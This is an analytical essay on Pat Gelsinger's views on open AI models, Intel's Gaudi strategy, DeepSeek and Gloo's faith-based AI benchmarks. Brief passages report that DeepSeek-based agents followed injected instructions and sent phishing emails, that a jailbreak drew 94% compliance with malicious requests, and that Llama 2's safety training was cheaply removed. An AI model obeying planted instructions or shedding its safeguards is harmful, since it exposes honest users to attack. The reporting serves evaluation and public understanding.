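# Pat Gelsinger's views on open AI models, faith-aligned AI and chip policy

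## Gelsinger's career and Intel's attempt to compete in AI

Pat Gelsinger (born 1961) is an American chip engineer and executive who ran Intel from February 2021 to December 2024. Since then he has become a prominent advocate of cheap, openly available AI models. He also argues that developers should judge AI by whether it helps people live well, including in their religious lives, and that the United States needs government policy to rebuild its chip industry. He is an engineer with more than four decades in the business and an investor with a financial stake in these issues.

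### Career and present interests

Gelsinger joined Intel in 1979, at 18, as a quality-control technician, and earned his engineering degrees while working there. He helped design the 80386 processor and then led the design of its successor, the 80486, which Intel introduced in 1989. In 2001 he became chief technology officer, Intel's first according to the trade publication The Next Platform. He left in 2009 for the data-storage company EMC, and in 2012 became chief executive of VMware, whose software runs many virtual servers on one physical server. Intel brought him back as chief executive in February 2021.

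He has held two jobs since March 2025, and he told the analyst Ian Cutress, in More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*, that he splits his time between them. He is executive chair and head of technology at Gloo, a Colorado company that sells technology to churches and other faith groups. The announcement of his appointment, Gloo (2025), also lists him as an investor. He is also a general partner at Playground Global, a venture firm that backs hardware and science start-ups. He said he was deeply involved in about ten companies and sat on most of their boards. Playground's holdings include xLight (light sources for chipmaking machines), NextSilicon (a processor that reconfigures itself to suit the task) and Snowcap (superconducting chips). He also works with Alva Energy, a nuclear power company.

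He therefore stands to gain if AI computing moves off today's dominant chips. He also gains if the US government keeps funding chip start-ups such as xLight, which has already won money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Gloo's growth depends on churches buying AI. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, but he usually has a stake in the issues he discusses.

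### Models and chips

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of text, which takes weeks or months on thousands of linked chips. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody types a question. Operators usually charge for inference by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes.

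An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. It isn't necessarily open source, because the developer may still keep the training data and code secret. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, at the owner's price. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose work Gelsinger praises, makes open-weight models, while the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed.

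A central processing unit (CPU), Intel's main product for most of its history, has a modest number of powerful cores and handles work in which each step depends on the last. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that do the same arithmetic at once. Engineers designed GPUs to compute the pixels of a video game in parallel, and the design also suits neural networks, because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers. In the interview with Cutress, Gelsinger illustrated the difference with the "if-then-else" statement. A CPU handles such branching easily, while a GPU, with its long pipelines, handles it badly. An accelerator is any chip that speeds up a particular kind of work for the CPU. GPUs are the most common accelerators for AI, but there are other designs, including Intel's Gaudi.

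### AI Everywhere

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on Nvidia's GPUs, in late 2022, and demand for those chips soared. Gelsinger presented Intel's response, called "AI Everywhere", in New York on 14 December 2023. Intel planned to compete with Nvidia where Nvidia was strong and also to shift part of the competition to markets where Intel already sold most of the chips.

The first such place was the personal computer. According to Intel (2023), the new Core Ultra processor had a small accelerator for AI work on the machine itself, and PC makers would put it in more than 230 designs over the following year. The second was the "edge", meaning computers close to where data arises, such as in shops, factories and hospitals. In the data centre, Intel offered a new generation of Xeon server CPUs that could run language models of up to about 20 billion parameters with a delay of under a tenth of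 a second. Models of that size were small for the time (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters), but they were enough for many business tasks, and customers who already owned Xeon servers would not need to buy GPUs.

This strategy was a bet on inference. Constellation Research's *Intel's AI everywhere strategy rides on AI PCs, edge, Xeon CPUs* reported that Gelsinger argued inference would happen at the edge instead of in the data centre. Intel stated in its release that demand for inference was 1.4 times as high on edge and personal devices as in data centres. The figure came from a 2023 survey by the research firm Evans Data, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of actual use.

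Gaudi was Intel's direct challenge to Nvidia. Intel had acquired the line in 2019 when it bought its designer, Habana Labs. At the New York event, Gelsinger held up Gaudi 3, due in 2024, and Intel's pitch emphasized price and the total cost of owning and running the chip. He also told reporters that Intel would compete for the whole AI data-centre market by selling CPUs and accelerators and by operating as a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. Its foundry customers could include even Nvidia.

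### The Gaudi sales target

CGTN (2024) carried the findings of a Reuters investigation into how Intel arrived at its sales projections for Gaudi before the launch. Teams inside the company predicted that they could sell at most $500 million of AI chips. Gelsinger told his executives that this was not enough and, by one source's account, that Intel had to project at least $1 billion. In July 2023 he told investors that Intel had a "pipeline of opportunities" worth more than $1 billion, led by Gaudi. Two sources told Reuters that Intel had not then secured enough manufacturing capacity from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the chips, to meet such a figure. Intel replied that his comments had accurately reflected prospective deals, and that no company converts every prospect into a sale.

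That defence is partly fair, since investors know that a pipeline is a list of possible sales. But Intel then set a 2024 revenue target of $500 million, the same sum his teams had given as their maximum, and missed that too. Gelsinger conceded the miss on the third-quarter earnings call in 2024. Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets* gives his two reasons, that customers were moving from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and that the software was not easy enough to use. The change of generation explains a slow quarter or two, but the software problem was more serious because it bore directly on his claims about Nvidia.

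### The case against Nvidia

Gelsinger had made that case publicly in December 2023, in a discussion at MIT. He acknowledged that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had worked hard at "throughput computing", the parallel arithmetic that graphics requires, but said Nvidia had then been "extraordinarily lucky" that AI needed the same thing. According to TweakTown's *Intel CEO on NVIDIA AI GPU dominance*, he added that Nvidia had not even wanted to support its first AI project. He thought Intel should have been the leader.

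His second argument concerned CUDA, the software programmers use to run general computing on Nvidia's GPUs. CUDA code does not run unmodified on a rival's chip, so a customer who wants to switch must rewrite and retest it. Developers also focus on the platform that already has the customers. SemiAnalysis' *How Nvidia's Empire Could Be Eroded* describes the result as a lock that also keeps developers away from rival hardware that may be better. Gelsinger accepted that this barrier existed but thought it would not last. In remarks published in Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO attacks Nvidia on AI*, he called the CUDA moat "shallow and small" and said that the entire industry was motivated to get rid of it.

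He had two reasons for this. First, Google, OpenAI and others were moving AI programming to a higher layer based on Python, where developers do not need to know which chip their code runs on. Second, the dependence mattered only for training. A trained model is a set of weights plus instructions for using them, so in principle any capable chip can run it. He expected inference to become the larger market, where all that would matter was how well a chip ran the model. Intel offered its own tools for inference, including OpenVINO, which prepares a trained model to run on different kinds of hardware.

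The argument is sound in principle, and the industry had good reason to want it to be true, since companies dislike depending on a single supplier. Its mistake was to treat "can run" as nearly the same as "runs well with little effort". Somebody still has to write the software that makes a model fast and reliable on a new chip, and customers compare that software with Nvidia's. Gaudi was supposed to benefit from a market in which CUDA no longer mattered, but by Gelsinger's own account Gaudi's software put buyers off. In January 2025 Intel cancelled Falcon Shores, the data-centre GPU it was counting on next. Michelle Johnston Holthaus, who had become interim co-chief executive after Gelsinger, said then that Intel had learned from Gaudi that "it's not enough to just deliver the silicon" (quoted in Meyer, 2025).

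In 2026, Cutress suggested to Gelsinger that no common software standard for mixed hardware had taken hold, including Intel's own oneAPI. Gelsinger answered with the example of DeepSeek, whose engineers had gained efficiency by bypassing layers of software and fitting their methods closely to the chips they had. If the best results come from working that close to the hardware, a software layer that hides the hardware sacrifices some performance, and the chip that engineers know best keeps an advantage.

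Gelsinger had a stronger case about inference. He told Cutress that Nvidia had accepted that GPUs are not optimised for inference, and had therefore made its deal for Groq, a start-up whose design was. He added that some twenty companies were now trying to do better. Constellation Research's *Intel to make GPUs; CEO Tan riffs on AI adoption* (2026) reported that Lip-Bu Tan, Gelsinger's successor, said Intel would make GPUs. Intel is also planning a chip for inference, Crescent Island, which according to Wccftech is its only accelerator with a clear direction. Demand for CPUs has also recovered somewhat. Benzinga's *Intel's CEO Just Made a Bold AI Prediction* (2026) reported that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said in July 2026 that customers were installing nearly as many CPUs as GPUs. He was counting units, and a data-centre GPU costs far more than a CPU, so CPU revenue is still far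 below GPU revenue.

### Luck and sixteen years of software

btarunr (2023) quickly replied to the charge of luck in *Intel Should be Leading the AI Hardware Market*, an editorial on the hardware site TechPowerUp, pointing out that Nvidia had spent 16 years getting to where it was. Nvidia built programming tools and a community of outside developers around CUDA, which dates from 2007, and about a decade later added circuits to its GPUs specifically for neural networks. Intel had plans for a comparable chip, Larrabee, by 2008, but kept acting like a CPU company and never gave the project the attention it needed.

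Both accounts can be true. Nobody at Nvidia in 2007 could have known how much demand language models would create, so that part was luck, but having mature software ready when the demand came was not. Gelsinger has moved towards this view in stages. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, he still said that Huang "got lucky with AI", and added that Huang had once told him as much. But he also praised Huang's tenacity in staying with throughput computing while the CPU was dominant, according to *Pat Gelsinger Repeats Observation that NVIDIA CEO "Got Lucky" with AI* (T0@st, 2025). He thought Intel's future might have been different if it had stuck with Larrabee, which he called his own project.

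He went further at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026 (Yang, *Pat Gelsinger*, 2026). He said that Intel, at the height of its strength in CPUs, had "sort of scoffed" at Nvidia's machines as something for gamers. *Intel's Former CEO Gelsinger Admits Firm 'Scoffed' at NVIDIA's GPUs* (Zafar, 2026) also quotes him on CUDA, which he now said had kept getting a little better, reminding him of Steve Jobs at Apple. This is close to what his critics had told him in 2023. His role had changed since then, from selling a rival chip to backing start-ups that may want Nvidia as a partner or customer.

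### Departure from Intel

Gelsinger left Intel on 1 December 2024. Intel announced his departure as a retirement, but Nellis (2025) reports in *Former Intel CEO Gelsinger joins religious-oriented tech firm Gloo for AI push* that he left after clashing with the board over his turnaround plans. Intel's shares lost more than half their value during his tenure.

Gelsinger says that when he returned to Intel, the company had given shareholders $100 billion over the previous five or six years, had not built a new factory in a decade, and had not been buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. He has an obvious interest in telling it that way. But whatever his account leaves out, Intel was already late in AI when he became chief executive. CUDA was 14 years old by then, and no one could have closed that gap by 2024. He can't attribute all of the delay to other people's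 tenures, though, because he was a senior executive at Intel until 2009, during CUDA's first two years and Larrabee's. When he says "we" scoffed, he is probably including himself.

Gelsinger is responsible for the Gaudi forecasts. He raised the projection above what his teams thought they could sell and, if Reuters' sources are right, before Intel had the supply to deliver it. He is also mostly responsible for the state of Gaudi's software. Intel already owned Habana when he took over, but he had nearly four years to make its chips easier to use, and for part of that time he was telling customers that Nvidia's software advantage was slight. His responsibility for Falcon Shores is harder to judge, because his successors cancelled it before it shipped, within two months of his leaving. It is too early to judge the factory programme, which took far more of Intel's money than Gaudi did.

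## DeepSeek and the case for open models

Gelsinger had been out of Intel for seven weeks when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It did about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek released the weights and sold access through its own service at a small fraction of OpenAI's price.

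A week later, on Monday 27 January, investors panicked and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to CTech's *Gelsinger bets on Nvidia after DeepSeek disruption; Altman promises groundbreaking AI*. They reasoned that if a good model needed so little hardware, AI companies would buy fewer chips. Gelsinger expected the opposite. That day he posted three "lessons" from computing history and said he was buying Nvidia shares. He expanded on the lessons in a second post on 3 February. Colvin (2025), in *Ex–Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger sees 3 reasons for optimism*, noted that Gelsinger was not picking winners among the AI companies.

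### The gas law and total spending

Gelsinger's first lesson was that computing "obeys the gas law", meaning it fills whatever space capital, power and cooling allow. Cheaper personal computers and mobile phones had enlarged the market for computing, and he expected the same of AI, which he thought was orders of magnitude too expensive for most of its possible uses. In February he linked this to the Jevons effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. RCR Wireless' *Bookmarks* recorded that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar point about AI that week.

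Whether spending rises depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted by RCR Wireless, gave the price of a million output tokens as $60 for o1 and $2.19 for R1, a 27-fold gap. A customer who switches to R1 spends more only by using more than 27 times as many tokens. If elasticity is a constant *e* and the price falls by a factor of *k*, use is multiplied by *k* to the power *e*, and spending by *k* to the power (*e* − 1). With *k* at 27 and *e* at 1.5, use grows about 140-fold and spending about fivefold. With *e* at 0.5, use grows about fivefold, but spending falls by about four-fifths.

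So it is easy to show that cheaper AI leads to more use, but much harder to show that it leads to more spending, which Gelsinger's purchase of Nvidia shares depended on. His gas metaphor doesn't support that second claim, because a gas fills its container without enlarging it. If budgets and power supplies set the limit, cheaper computing means more answers for the same money. He needs the Jevons effect to argue that spending will rise, but he treats it and the gas metaphor as interchangeable, as he did again in his 2026 interview with More Than Moore.

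Prices and spending have since moved as he expected. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans by the four companies that add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected cheap models to soon reduce demand for chips were wrong.

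That doesn't prove the Jevons effect, which requires lower prices to have caused the extra spending. Models can also do far more than they could in January 2025, so customers may be paying for new abilities rather than more use of the old ones. R1-level answers are now very cheap, yet hosts are dropping the models that give them. In August, DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2026) told customers to move from a smaller model derived from R1 to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Companies also build data centres before customers use them, so capital spending partly reflects the demand executives expect. Some of the money also covers higher prices for parts, since memory chips have been scarce.

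What users pay would be better evidence. As an illustration, Gelsinger described to Cutress an employer who spends $100,000 on tokens for an engineer with a $200,000 salary. He said he saw no limit yet to the value of such spending, but gave no data. He thinks AI is still far too expensive and wants inference to become 10,000 times better, a figure he reached by comparing it with the energy, computing and cost of web search. At Epoch's estimated rate of improvement, that would take about three and a half years, though the estimate includes gains from better models as well as better hardware.

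Chip sellers have a reason to like this argument. When Nvidia gave away its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model in August 2026, Jensen Huang argued that free AI means more demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Gelsinger has the same interest through his shares and Playground's chip start-ups.

### Engineering under constraints

US export rules kept Nvidia's best chips from DeepSeek, and Gelsinger's second lesson was that the shortage had made its engineers inventive. He recalled the computer scientist Donald Knuth telling him that Knuth did his best work when resources were scarcest. When critics questioned how much DeepSeek had achieved, Gelsinger named three techniques in reply.

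One was mixture-of-experts. A conventional language model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic to roughly an eighteenth. The model still needs as much memory, because the next token may need different experts and the operator has to keep all of them loaded.

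Multi-head latent attention does save memory. Attention is the step in which a model relates the current token to earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, and on a long text this store can take up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's entry into a much shorter list of numbers. In its 2024 paper on V2, V3's predecessor, DeepSeek reported that V2's store was 93% smaller than its previous model's. The saving matters most for a model like R1, which writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

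Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gave R1 its reasoning ability. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. Training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to grade the individual steps, as they would in process reward modelling, which costs more. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3 using only this method, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Gelsinger mistakenly wrote that the method had needed just 800,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek used those samples as worked examples in a separate stage of ordinary supervised training, and about a quarter of them had nothing to do with reasoning.

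Some of DeepSeek's efficiency clearly came from scarcity. It trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and its engineers wrote low-level code to hide the delay. But Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced the modern mixture-of-experts layer in 2017 at Google, which had plenty of computers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently did not see the shortage as an advantage. He said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

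### What DeepSeek's training cost

Gelsinger said DeepSeek's costs were 10 to 50 times lower than its rivals'. Press reports at the time, including NDTV (2025), said R1 cost about $5.5 million to train, but that figure is for V3. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for V3's final training run and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the further training to turn V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

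These sums leave out salaries, earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Dongsoo Lee, a director at the South Korean company Naver Cloud, compared the figure to pricing a new drug by its manufacturing cost while ignoring the clinical trials. The Korean blogger hyeok (2025) reprinted Lee's rebuttal beside Gelsinger's post in *DeepSeek 쇼크로부터 우리가 얻어가야할 교훈들 + 반론*. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, in servers worth about $1.6 billion. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, went further and said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which the export rules banned. Wilkins pointed out in *Former Intel CEO Says After Seeing DeepSeek, He's Done With OpenAI* that Wang offered no evidence.

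Gelsinger conceded that outsiders would never have full transparency, but maintained that "all evidence" showed training was 10 to 50 times cheaper than o1's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger's startup chose China's DeepSeek instead of OpenAI* (2025). Comparing only final training runs, that would mean o1 cost between $60 million and $300 million. OpenAI has not published the figure. The nearest public number comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, but Sonnet was the older model and training costs fall several-fold each year. Amodei runs a competitor, but his figure is at least specific. A tenfold saving over o1 is possible, but no public evidence supports a fiftyfold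 saving.

None of this explains the 27-fold gap in price, which concerns inference. A price includes the seller's margin, and OpenAI had little competition for o1. Walter Goodwin, whose start-up Fractile designs inference chips, told CTech that DeepSeek had not revolutionized the cost of running models. Lee added that the American host Together AI charged more for V3 than for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, and he attributed this to the memory that mixture-of-experts requires. A host with many users can spread that memory over all of them, which a small host can't. The price per token can also be misleading, because some models need more tokens to finish the same job.

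### From openness to trust

Gelsinger's third lesson was that "open wins", and in February he added that it "enables trust". He called this lesson the most critical of the three. He contrasts language models with search engines, which send people to websites where they can see who is speaking. A language model combines what it has absorbed into a single answer and presents it persuasively as the truth, so readers receive its errors and moral assumptions without warning. Gelsinger thinks people therefore need a way to check whether a model is accurate and fits their values, and that the owner's assurance isn't enough. In his view, outsiders must be able to examine the training data and algorithms, and to measure the model against shared standards that cover values as well as performance.

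He also cited Linux, the GCC compiler, USB and Wi-Fi as historical evidence that open wins "every time it is given a proper shot". The condition makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone can say that an open project that lost never had a proper shot. Some examples from his own career count against the claim. Intel grew rich on its closely guarded x86 processor design, and Nvidia's closed CUDA beat an open rival, OpenCL. USB and Wi-Fi also differ from AI models because they are agreed rules for connecting devices, and companies build closed products that follow them.

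The argument about trust is better, but DeepSeek doesn't meet the standard it sets. In the same post that praised R1, Gelsinger wrote that "we need to know what the training datasets are", and DeepSeek has not released them. Lee made this objection within a day or so, calling R1 open-weight and not open-source. Nobody can read R1's 671 billion numbers the way programmers can read the source code of Linux, line by line. Without the data, outsiders can't establish where a model picked up a falsehood, or whether its developer trained it on questions that testers later use. The Allen Institute for AI, whose work Gelsinger praised in February, comes closer to his standard by publishing the data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights.

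Open weights still let users run a model on their own machines, which keeps private questions private. Users can also keep one version for as long as they like, whereas the owner of a closed model may change or withdraw it. They can retrain the model too. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

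Testing a model requires less openness than Gelsinger suggests. Gloo's *Our AI Models* describes tests the company ran on both open and commercial models, and Gloo doesn't need a commercial model's weights to test it. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked highest in Gloo's December 2025 evaluations, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026).

### Security, bias and weights that nobody can recall

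In his February post, Gelsinger welcomed testimony in favour of AI standards from Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in Lutnick's department, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones.

CAISI first tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. An attacker can hide instructions in a page that the agent reads. Agents built on R1's updated version were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common trick for getting round safety training, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models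 also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini matched DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average.

The differences are too large to dismiss just because the US government wants American AI to win and Lutnick presented the results as a warning against foreign models. The agent result matters most to an organisation like a church, because in that test the victim is an honest user. But DeepSeek had published the weights, which let CAISI, and anyone who wanted to check its work, run the models on their own servers. Gelsinger had this kind of scrutiny in mind, though the model he had praised did badly under it.

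Critics of open weights also object more generally that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. The owner of a closed model can fix a flaw, ban a user or shut the service down. Users can also remove an open model's safety training. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues stripped it from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and less than $200. If a future open model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, its developer could not withdraw it.

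Those who favour openness reply that open models should be judged by the risk they add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should compare an open model with what a wrongdoer can already do using search engines and closed models, and that few studies had done so. Ng accused some American companies of exaggerating dangers such as human extinction to get regulation that would stifle open competitors. He warned that if the United States held back, businesses would build on models that reflect China's values. Open models also help defenders, who can study and harden them.

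For R1 the reply was reasonable, because closed models of similar ability were already on sale. It gets weaker as models improve, because the comparison with a search engine is no longer reassuring once a model can do things that people couldn't learn by searching. The delay between closed and open models then becomes important, because it gives defenders time to prepare. In his two posts, Gelsinger asks whether people can trust a model but doesn't address the critics' concern that people will misuse it.

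### Gloo's choice of models

When R1 appeared, Gloo was already selling an assistant called KALLM (Kingdom-Aligned Large Language Model, also written Kallm). Gloo (2025) described churches using KALLM to build assistants trained on their own sermons. At the end of January, Gelsinger said his engineers were running R1 but could access o1 only through OpenAI's service. Gloo planned to rebuild KALLM entirely on open models within two weeks, according to TechTwisted's *Former Intel CEO Abandons OpenAI for DeepSeek's Open Source Model*.

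On 6 February, Gloo announced Gloo Open. The company would copy open models onto its own servers and adjust them to a customer's chosen values, using a training process it called "proprietary". The announcement (Gloo, 2025) named models from Meta and the French developer Mistral but did not mention DeepSeek.

By March 2026 Gloo had changed what it sold, and its AI Studio gave developers access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as open ones (Gloo, 2026). Gloo's current catalogue, *Supported models*, lists Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT alongside DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Developers can call a model directly at the list price or pay 6.5% more for a version with Gloo's guardrails. Gelsinger said in July 2026 that customers could choose any model and Gloo would put protections around it, according to CBINEWS's *Pat Gelsinger掌舵Gloo，引领信仰组织迈入AI时代* (2026).

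This is sensible business, but it is hard to reconcile with his February claim that AI models "must be open". Gloo now asks customers to trust the filters and tests it adds, which also work on closed models. His January post also made a more modest claim, that no closed ecosystem should become "the one and only" in AI. Offering both open and closed models is consistent with that.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

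The strongest models in late 2026 are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. This gap hardly matters for many uses, including most of what a church would want from an assistant. It matters more for long programming tasks and research, where customers pay for the best model they can get.

Gelsinger also predicted that DeepSeek would help reset the industry's view of openness, and he was largely right. Within days of R1's success, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source, and in August 2025 the company released its own open-weight models. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, August 2026) and followed it in October with the far larger Muse Spark Open. Gibson (2026) reports in *Intel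 throws support behind Meta's Muse Spark Open* that the larger model has 816 billion parameters and that Intel supported it on its chips from the day of release. Anyone may download it, but at one byte per parameter it needs more than 800 gigabytes of memory, so most small organisations will have to rent it from a company with the hardware to run it.

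## AI measured by human flourishing and Christian faith

Gloo sells access to other companies' models, so it has to give churches a reason to buy them through Gloo, and Gelsinger's reason is moral. According to Religion News Service's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger hopes Gloo can make AI a force*, he said when he took up his post in March 2025 that technology is neutral and that people can shape it for good or bad. Religious leaders had little say in how the internet and mobile phones developed, and he wants them to help shape AI. He also wants AI to do more than avoid harm. He said people can trust it only if it is dependable and secure, fits their values and helps them flourish.

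His case is strongest for personal questions. A model that advises someone on whether to forgive a friend or leave a job has to weigh some considerations more heavily than others, and its developers influence which ones. Believers have as much right as anyone to ask whose priorities the model reflects. He also calls the technology neutral, which is a little odd given this argument. He presumably means that developers can build AI to serve many different values, since any finished model already favours some.

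### What churches buy

Much of Gloo's business is ordinary office software. SiliconANGLE's *Faith Tech* (2026) describes tools for texting, emailing, managing volunteers and keeping in touch with donors. One customer, St. Mark Missionary Church in Indiana, uses them to follow up with first-time visitors and to text members a reminder to pray every Monday at 5:17 p.m. (after the verse in Thessalonians about praying without ceasing). Gloo went public in November 2025, raising $73 million according to Fudzilla, and expects revenue of $195 million in 2026. It has bought several companies and had not yet made a profit when Gelsinger spoke to SiliconANGLE in July.

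Gloo's AI products include Faith Assistant, a chatbot that churches can offer their members. Scott Beck, Gloo's chief executive, told Religion News Service that it draws on biblical material and then on the church's own sermons. Gloo starts from an evangelical perspective and adapts the service to other denominations. It also fine-tunes some open models, training them further on chosen examples. With closed models, it mostly adds instructions and source texts and filters the answers.

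Gelsinger said in July that the major models quote the Bible with 60% to 70% accuracy and that Gloo's added layer guarantees 100%. In 2025, Beck told the Financial Times that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were 15% inaccurate on Bible verses. Neither man explained how Gloo measured accuracy, so the models' error rate is uncertain. The guarantee is plausible, because a program can copy a verse from a database instead of having the model generate it.

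An AI assistant can quote a religious text accurately and still give bad advice. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested how well AI assistants counsel Muslims. In one scenario, a user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each of them about kind words the other had never said. Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, found a genuine saying of the Prophet that permits a benevolent untruth to make peace. It then praised the plan and wrote the fabricated messages. Kadous and Olsen gave this response their lowest mark because the saying, though genuine, did not justify the user's plan.

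### How the FAI Benchmark works

In February 2025, Gloo (2025) promised standards for judging models on values as well as performance. The Flourishing AI Benchmark followed in July. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

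More than three-quarters of the questions are objective, with a known right answer. The rest are subjective requests for advice, such as how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated. A judge model, acting as an expert in the relevant field, grades the responses to these requests. It answers 25 yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether the advice is actionable, and a formula turns the weighted answers into a score from 0 to 100, with harmful responses receiving 0.

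Judges for the other dimensions then look at the same answer. If a reply about retirement savings recommends talking to one's family, the relationships judge grades it too. The tangential score is the average of these extra grades. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of its objective, subjective and tangential scores (the cube root of their product), and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. A geometric mean falls sharply when any one part is low, so a model can't make up for a bad result with a good one elsewhere.

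OpenAI's o3 scored 74 on objective questions about faith, 43 on subjective ones and 25 on the tangential measure. Its overall score is the cube root of 74 × 43 × 25, which is 43, whereas an ordinary average would be 47. Without the tangential part, the score would be about 56. o3 therefore lost about 13 points because the faith judge gave low marks to what it wrote when other subjects, such as money or health, touched on religion.

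Of the 28 models, o3 ranked first with 72 overall. Leaving out Faith would raise its score to about 78. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65, the best result for an open-weight model and level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also had the highest objective score on Faith (76). No model reached the target of 90 overall or in any dimension.

### Problems with the test

Hilliard and colleagues ran each model only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. They call the target score of 90 "somewhat arbitrary". One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, came from the same company as the winner, and the researchers acknowledge that research is mixed on whether models favour models from their own family. GPT-4o mini was also a weak choice of judge by the benchmark's own standard, since it scored 53, fourth from last.

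The questions came largely from whatever datasets were available. About 22% of them belong to a single multiple-choice set on moral scenarios, which supplies all the objective questions on character. GPT-4o mini got 6% of these right, although random guessing among four options would get 25%. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the question format more than bad moral judgment. The problem persisted in later rounds. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026), GPT-5.1's accuracy on the objective character questions fell from 83% to 37% between December 2025 and June 2026.

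The decision to include Faith is more debatable. Six of the dimensions come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose his core components because nearly everyone wants them and values them for their own sake. He instead treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing, along with family, work and education. Gloo added Faith partly because research by the Barna Group, in which Gloo has invested, shows that active churchgoers tend to flourish more in other parts of life.

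That finding supports VanderWeele's arrangement better than Gloo's. If faith improves people's health and relationships, a test that scores health and relationships already captures the benefit. The better argument for a separate Faith dimension is that many believers regard communion with God as part of a good life, whatever else it brings them. Faith is therefore a reasonable measure for believers, but a poor one for a universal score, because many people don't want communion with God.

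### The Christian version

Gloo announced FAI-C in December 2025. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) report cutting the question set to 807, with more subjective questions, and then evaluating 20 models by two sets of criteria, one general and one Christian. The table compares the average scores with those from July.

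| Dimension | General, July 2025 (28 models) | General, December 2025 (20 models) | Christian, December 2025 (20 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 35 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 65 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 56 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 81 | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 67 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 58 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 72 | 80 | 75 |
| Overall | 60 | 78 | 61 |

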